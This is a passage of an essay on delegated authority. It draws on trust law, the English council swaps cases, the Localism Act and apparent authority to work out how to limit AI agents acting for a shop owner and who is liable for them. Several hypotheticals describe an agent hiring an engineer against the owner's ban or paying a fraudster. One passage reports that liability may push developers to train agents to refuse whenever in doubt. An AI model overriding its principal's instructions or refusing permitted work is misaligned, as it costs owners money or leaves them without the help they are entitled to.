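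*An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (Sitkoff, 2004) analyses trusts in terms of agency costs, which include the losses a manager causes and the expense of supervising one. In those terms, the old law saved on supervision by giving up most of the benefits of management. The new law provides those benefits but requires spending on accounts, lawyers and judges.

Accountability does not cover every loss, even for trustees. Courts judge a trustee's prudence by how the trustee decided, not by how the investment turned out, so the beneficiaries bear the losses from careful decisions that go badly. Trust law also kept some limits that apply beforehand. Trustees who buy trust property for themselves normally break the duty of loyalty even if the price was fair, and the beneficiaries can cancel the sale. A court would often struggle to tell a fair price from an unfair one years later, so the law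 forbids the purchase unless the trust's terms, a court or the beneficiaries have approved it.

An AI agent can keep more complete records than most trustees at very little cost. But it owns nothing, so a court order against it would be worthless, and the prospect of one gives it no reason to be careful. For broad authority to be safe for the same reasons it is fairly safe in trusts, a person or company with money has to be liable for what the agent does.

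### The council that bet on interest rates

Outsiders can also suffer when a delegate turns out to have had no authority. English banks learned this from interest-rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments on a sum that neither lends to the other. If one pays a fixed 10% on £1 million and the other pays the market rate, then at a market rate of 15% the second party pays the first a net £50,000 a year. A borrower can use a swap to protect itself against a change in interest rates or to bet on one.

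Hammersmith and Fulham, a London borough council, made its first swap in 1983. Between 1987 and 1989 it entered into 592 transactions with a notional total of £6 billion, according to Braithwaite's *The Financial Courts*. It had borrowed £390 million, so the transactions went far beyond protecting its own loans. The council's expenditure was £85.7 million, according to the court record cited in Ariyo's *The 'Hedging or Speculation' Question in Determining the Capacity of Public Bodies*. If all the transactions had been simple bets on falling interest rates, each rise of one percentage point would have cost the council £60 million a year. Most were more complicated, but the council was betting heavily on a fall, and rates rose.

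Accountability began by chance in 1988, when a new employee on a Goldman Sachs trading desk noticed how many swaps the council had made, all on the same side, and telephoned the Audit Commission, which appointed councils' auditors. Neither the council's own auditor nor its elected members had known of any significant exposure. The council continued trading for months after the auditors began to investigate.

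The auditor then challenged the swaps in court. The Local Government Act 1972 didn't mention swaps, and the market for them appeared only in about 1981. But the Act let councils borrow and do things incidental to their functions. The Court of Appeal thought these powers could cover swaps that managed the risk on a council's loans, and called such swaps a "newly fashioned tool" for an old responsibility.

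The highest court, the House of Lords, disagreed in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991). Lord Templeman wrote that a council "is not a sovereign body" and can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorised. The court held that no swap was incidental to borrowing, so all of Hammersmith's swaps were void, as were about 400 others made by an estimated 77 councils.

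The banks wrote off an estimated £600 million. They asked for legislation to rescue the contracts, but that May a minister told the House of Lords (1991) that the government had decided not to change the parties' legal obligations. The limit on councils' powers had partly worked, since it saved local taxpayers from debts that officials had run up without authority. But it had not stopped the officials from making the swaps. It also helped the council that had gambled most, while councils that had used swaps carefully could no longer use them at all.

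Outsiders have since looked for protection that doesn't depend on reading a council's powers correctly. Lenders already had it, because by statute they need not ask whether a council has power to borrow (House of Lords, 1991). The Local Government (Contracts) Act 1997 let councils certify certain contracts, and provided a way to work out what each side owed if a court later found the contract beyond the council's powers (Local Government Lawyer). A contract can also provide protection. Credit Suisse recovered money from the Dutch housing association Vestia on transactions beyond Vestia's powers, because Vestia had made a contractual promise about its capacity (Bryan Cave).

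The disputes continue, and in 2026 the High Court in London ruled for the bank Dexia over its swaps with the city of Turin, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The Italian swaps litigation*.

### A general power for councils

Parliament eventually gave English councils the opposite default. Since 2012, section 1 of the *Localism Act 2011* (2011) has given a council "power to do anything that individuals generally may do", even if no public body has done it before. In June 2026 Parliament extended the power to combined authorities, which cover several council areas, and to national park authorities. The power comes with limits, which the official notes to the *Localism Act 2011* set out:

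- A council must obey restrictions in earlier statutes, including any attached to an older power to do the same thing.
- It can't use the power to hand its functions to someone else or to change how it is governed.
- It may charge for a service only if the customer has agreed to receive it and the council has no duty to provide it. Unless it is trading commercially, it may recover no more than the cost.
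- It may trade commercially only through a company.
- Ministers can add restrictions and conditions by order.

A council can't use the power to raise taxes either, according to a research note for the Northern Ireland Assembly. The restriction on delegation and governance would suit an AI agent particularly well. Under the same rule, the shop's agent could do most things an owner could, but could not pass its job to another agent or change its own permissions.

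There is little evidence on how councils have used the power. An earlier statute had let them do anything to promote the economic, social or environmental well-being of their area, but Local Government Lawyer cites research that only 15% of local areas had used it. In 2009 the Court of Appeal ruled that this earlier power did not let London councils set up a mutual insurance company, and councils became more cautious. The UK Government gave both the low use and the ruling as reasons for replacing the earlier power.

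The new power seems to have changed councils' behaviour only slightly at first. In a survey reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Boldly going*, 49% of respondents said the power had made no difference to councils' willingness to take risks, and 45% saw a slight positive difference. In 2013 the Local Government Association, which represents councils, found that some had used the power to lend to local businesses or to protect mortgage lenders against losses (CIPFA's *LGA calls for more general competence freedoms*). The association also complained about the remaining limits on trading and charging. This early evidence doesn't show whether councils used the power well.

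Meanwhile, accountability became weaker. Councillors who had spent public money unlawfully could be ordered to repay it personally until a statute of 2000 ended the practice. The Audit Commission closed in 2015. In June 2023 Woking Borough Council announced that it faced a deficit of about £1.2 billion, after borrowing heavily to finance property schemes. Several statutes had allowed the borrowing and lending, so the general power was not solely responsible. But that autumn auditors met the deadline for only about 1% of English local bodies' accounts. A government that widens a delegate's authority and relies on accountability has to keep funding it, and may be tempted to cut that funding when nothing seems to be going wrong.

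A general power also does not fully reassure outsiders. *Interest rate swaps*, by the finance lawyers Waller and Dorling, discusses a swap that Plymouth City Council made to fix the interest rate on its borrowing. Waller and Dorling think there are sound arguments that the general power covers the swap, but the chief executive of CIPFA, the professional body for public finance, said publicly that the council had acted outside its powers. Waller and Dorling add that banks' lawyers typically insist on an express power to make swaps even when a company's objects are unrestricted. A supplier may likewise want to see an express power before signing a large contract with somebody's AI agent. An owner who chooses default-permit may therefore still have to list the most valuable acts by name so that others will agree to them.

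### What the engineer is entitled to believe

The swaps were void because the councils themselves had no power to make them. A shop owner does have the power to hire an engineer, so if the owner's agent hires one against instructions, the engineer may still be able to make the owner pay.

Under the rule of apparent authority, set out in section 2.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent can bind its principal without permission if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose the shop owner has privately told the agent never to arrange repairs, but lets it write from the shop's email address and introduce itself as the shop's manager. The engineer receives an ordinary request to mend a freezer and doesn't know about the ban. The owner would probably have to pay the £300, even though the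 agent disobeyed.

Default-deny therefore limits what the agent may do, but it doesn't necessarily protect the owner from people who have never seen the agent's instructions. The owner can protect the shop by telling them the agent's limits. If every email from the agent includes a notice that it cannot agree to spend more than £500, a supplier who accepts a £5,000 order will find it hard to claim it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

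An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have permission. In *Armagas v. Mundogas* (1986), a manager falsely said the company had approved a three-year ship charter. The other side knew the manager had no general authority to agree to such a deal, and the House of Lords held that the company was not bound. An AI agent can confidently state that it has authority whether or not it does, so a careful supplier should look for confirmation from the owner, or for a credential that the owner issued and the supplier can check.

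Principals can also be liable for what an agent tells people, even if the agent makes no contract. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about claiming a reduced bereavement fare. The tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement, not apparent authority. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions this case and another in which a chief executive honoured wrong prices the company's software had quoted to customers.

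Apparent authority puts the loss on the principal, whereas the rule in *Hazell* put it on the outsider. For AI agents, the principal should usually bear it. The owner chose the agent, wrote its instructions and gave it an email account, while the engineer saw only a request for a repair. But outsiders should bear the loss if they ignore obvious warnings, since otherwise they would have no reason to query a strange order. Modern trust statutes are more generous to outsiders. The 1964 Act fully protects anyone who deals with a trustee unless they actually know that the trustee is exceeding the trust's powers. That protection is easier to accept when the trustee is a solvent bank that the beneficiaries can sue.

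### Who answers for an agent that owns nothing

When a human agent acts without authority, the principal can often recover the loss from the agent. If the principal isn't bound by the agent's act, the outsider can usually sue the agent for wrongly implying they had authority. Neither claim works against software. The loss stays with the principal or the outsider unless one of them can pass it to the model's developer or to the deployer, the business that sets up the agent and offers it to users.

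Many legal rules also depend on what somebody intended, and it is doubtful whether AI agents have intentions in the relevant sense. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that the law should therefore judge AI systems by objective standards, such as whether the behaviour was reasonable. The people and companies who design and use the systems would be responsible for meeting those standards. On this view, a company can't reduce its duty of care by replacing an employee with a program, because otherwise businesses would have a reason to give their riskiest jobs to software.

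Some courts and legislatures have moved in this direction. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading software on a cryptocurrency exchange had sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the software's programmer knew, found no knowledge that the other traders were making a mistake, and held that the exchange had been wrong to reverse the trades. The programmer could roughly predict what the software would do because it followed fixed rules, whereas a language model's developer often can't make such predictions. California has since barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

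These rules stop everyone from blaming the agent, but they don't settle which of the people behind it should pay. Kolt raises the question with Suleyman's example of an agent told to make $1 million, and argues that liability will need new technical and legal infrastructure. A sensible first question is who could have prevented the loss at the least expense. If the owner let the agent pay invoices of any size, the owner could have set a limit. If the deployer's software dropped the owner's limits from a summary, as in the experiment by Ying and colleagues, the deployer could have preserved them. If the model acts on the same false email in thousands of shops, the developer is best placed to fix it.

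Contracts can undo this. Suppose a developer charges each shop £20 a month and its terms limit its liability to a year's fees, or £240. Adding a check would cost the developer £1 a year per shop and reduce the chance of a £20,000 fraud from 0.5% to 0.4%. The check would prevent an average loss of £20 per shop, far more than it costs. But it would reduce the developer's expected payments by only 24p, so liability alone gives the developer no reason to add it. Concern for its reputation might, if customers find out which models are easily fooled.

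Removing the cap would help only if the developer could pay. A small developer with £1 million in assets would be insolvent long before compensating 10,000 shops that each lost £20,000. Trusts largely avoid this problem because many professional trustees are banks. Requiring the developer or deployer to carry insurance would serve the same purpose for AI agents, and would give insurers a reason to check how the agents behave.

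Liability also encourages agents to refuse. A developer that pays for every wrong act, but not for food that spoils while an agent does nothing, will train its agents to do nothing when in doubt. An owner who granted broad authority would then get an agent that behaves as if it were under default-deny. The developer could promise to pay for unreasonable refusals as well, but proving what an agent should have done is harder than pointing to a payment it made.

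Desai and Riedl doubt that applying agency law directly to software makes sense. They use the law to identify harms and look to engineering for ways to avoid them. An AI agent usually acts through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. The business that runs the receiving program decides which requests its API will accept. Desai and Riedl argue that such controls may discipline an AI agent more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. They also want developers to train AI agents in the fiduciary duties of loyalty that current computer science lacks, and to have agents explain their actions so that users can stop or reverse them.

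Their approach makes accountability and limits less like alternatives, because liability can't deter the agent but can give its developer, deployer or owner a reason to limit it. For software, much of the benefit of accountability afterwards is therefore that it leads people to set better limits in advance.

### What a court can put right

The banks in the swaps litigation recovered part of their money. The German bank Westdeutsche Landesbank paid Islington council £2,500,000 under a swap made in June 1987 and received £1,354,474.07, leaving a balance of £1,145,525.93 (Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v Islington London Borough Council*). The courts ordered the council to repay the balance, but in 1996 the House of Lords allowed only simple interest, according to a case summary, *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council*. The House of Lords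 also held in *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council et al* (1998) that banks could recover money they had paid because they misunderstood the law.

So a court could reverse the payments under a void contract, though in Islington's case this took nine years and the bank didn't get the profit it had expected. It helped that both parties were easy to find and that the council could pay. Many of an AI agent's mistakes will be harder to reverse.

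| What went wrong | What the owner may get back | What usually stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the wrong goods | The price, if the supplier accepts returns | Delivery costs and time |
| The agent pays a fraudster | Whatever the bank can still recover | The rest, unless someone else is liable |
| The agent sends customer records to a stranger | Perhaps compensation | The customers' privacy |
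| The agent deletes the shop's accounts | The files, if there is a backup | Work done since the last backup |
| The agent leaves the freezer broken | Perhaps an insurance payment | The food |

Even if a developer compensated the owner, or a bank recovered some of the money, it would rarely be sensible to change a supplier's bank details because of an email. If the owner were left with only a tenth of the £20,000 loss, that would still far exceed the gain from acting on a genuine request. Compensation would only shift the rest of the loss to the developer.

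For a £300 repair, accountability afterwards may be enough. The sum is small, the owner will see the bill, and the owner can sue the engineer's business if it overcharges. The owner can reasonably give the agent general authority over such repairs and check the accounts each month. Sharing customer records or the door code needs a limit beforehand, because nobody can make a stranger forget them and the owner may never learn that the agent sent them.
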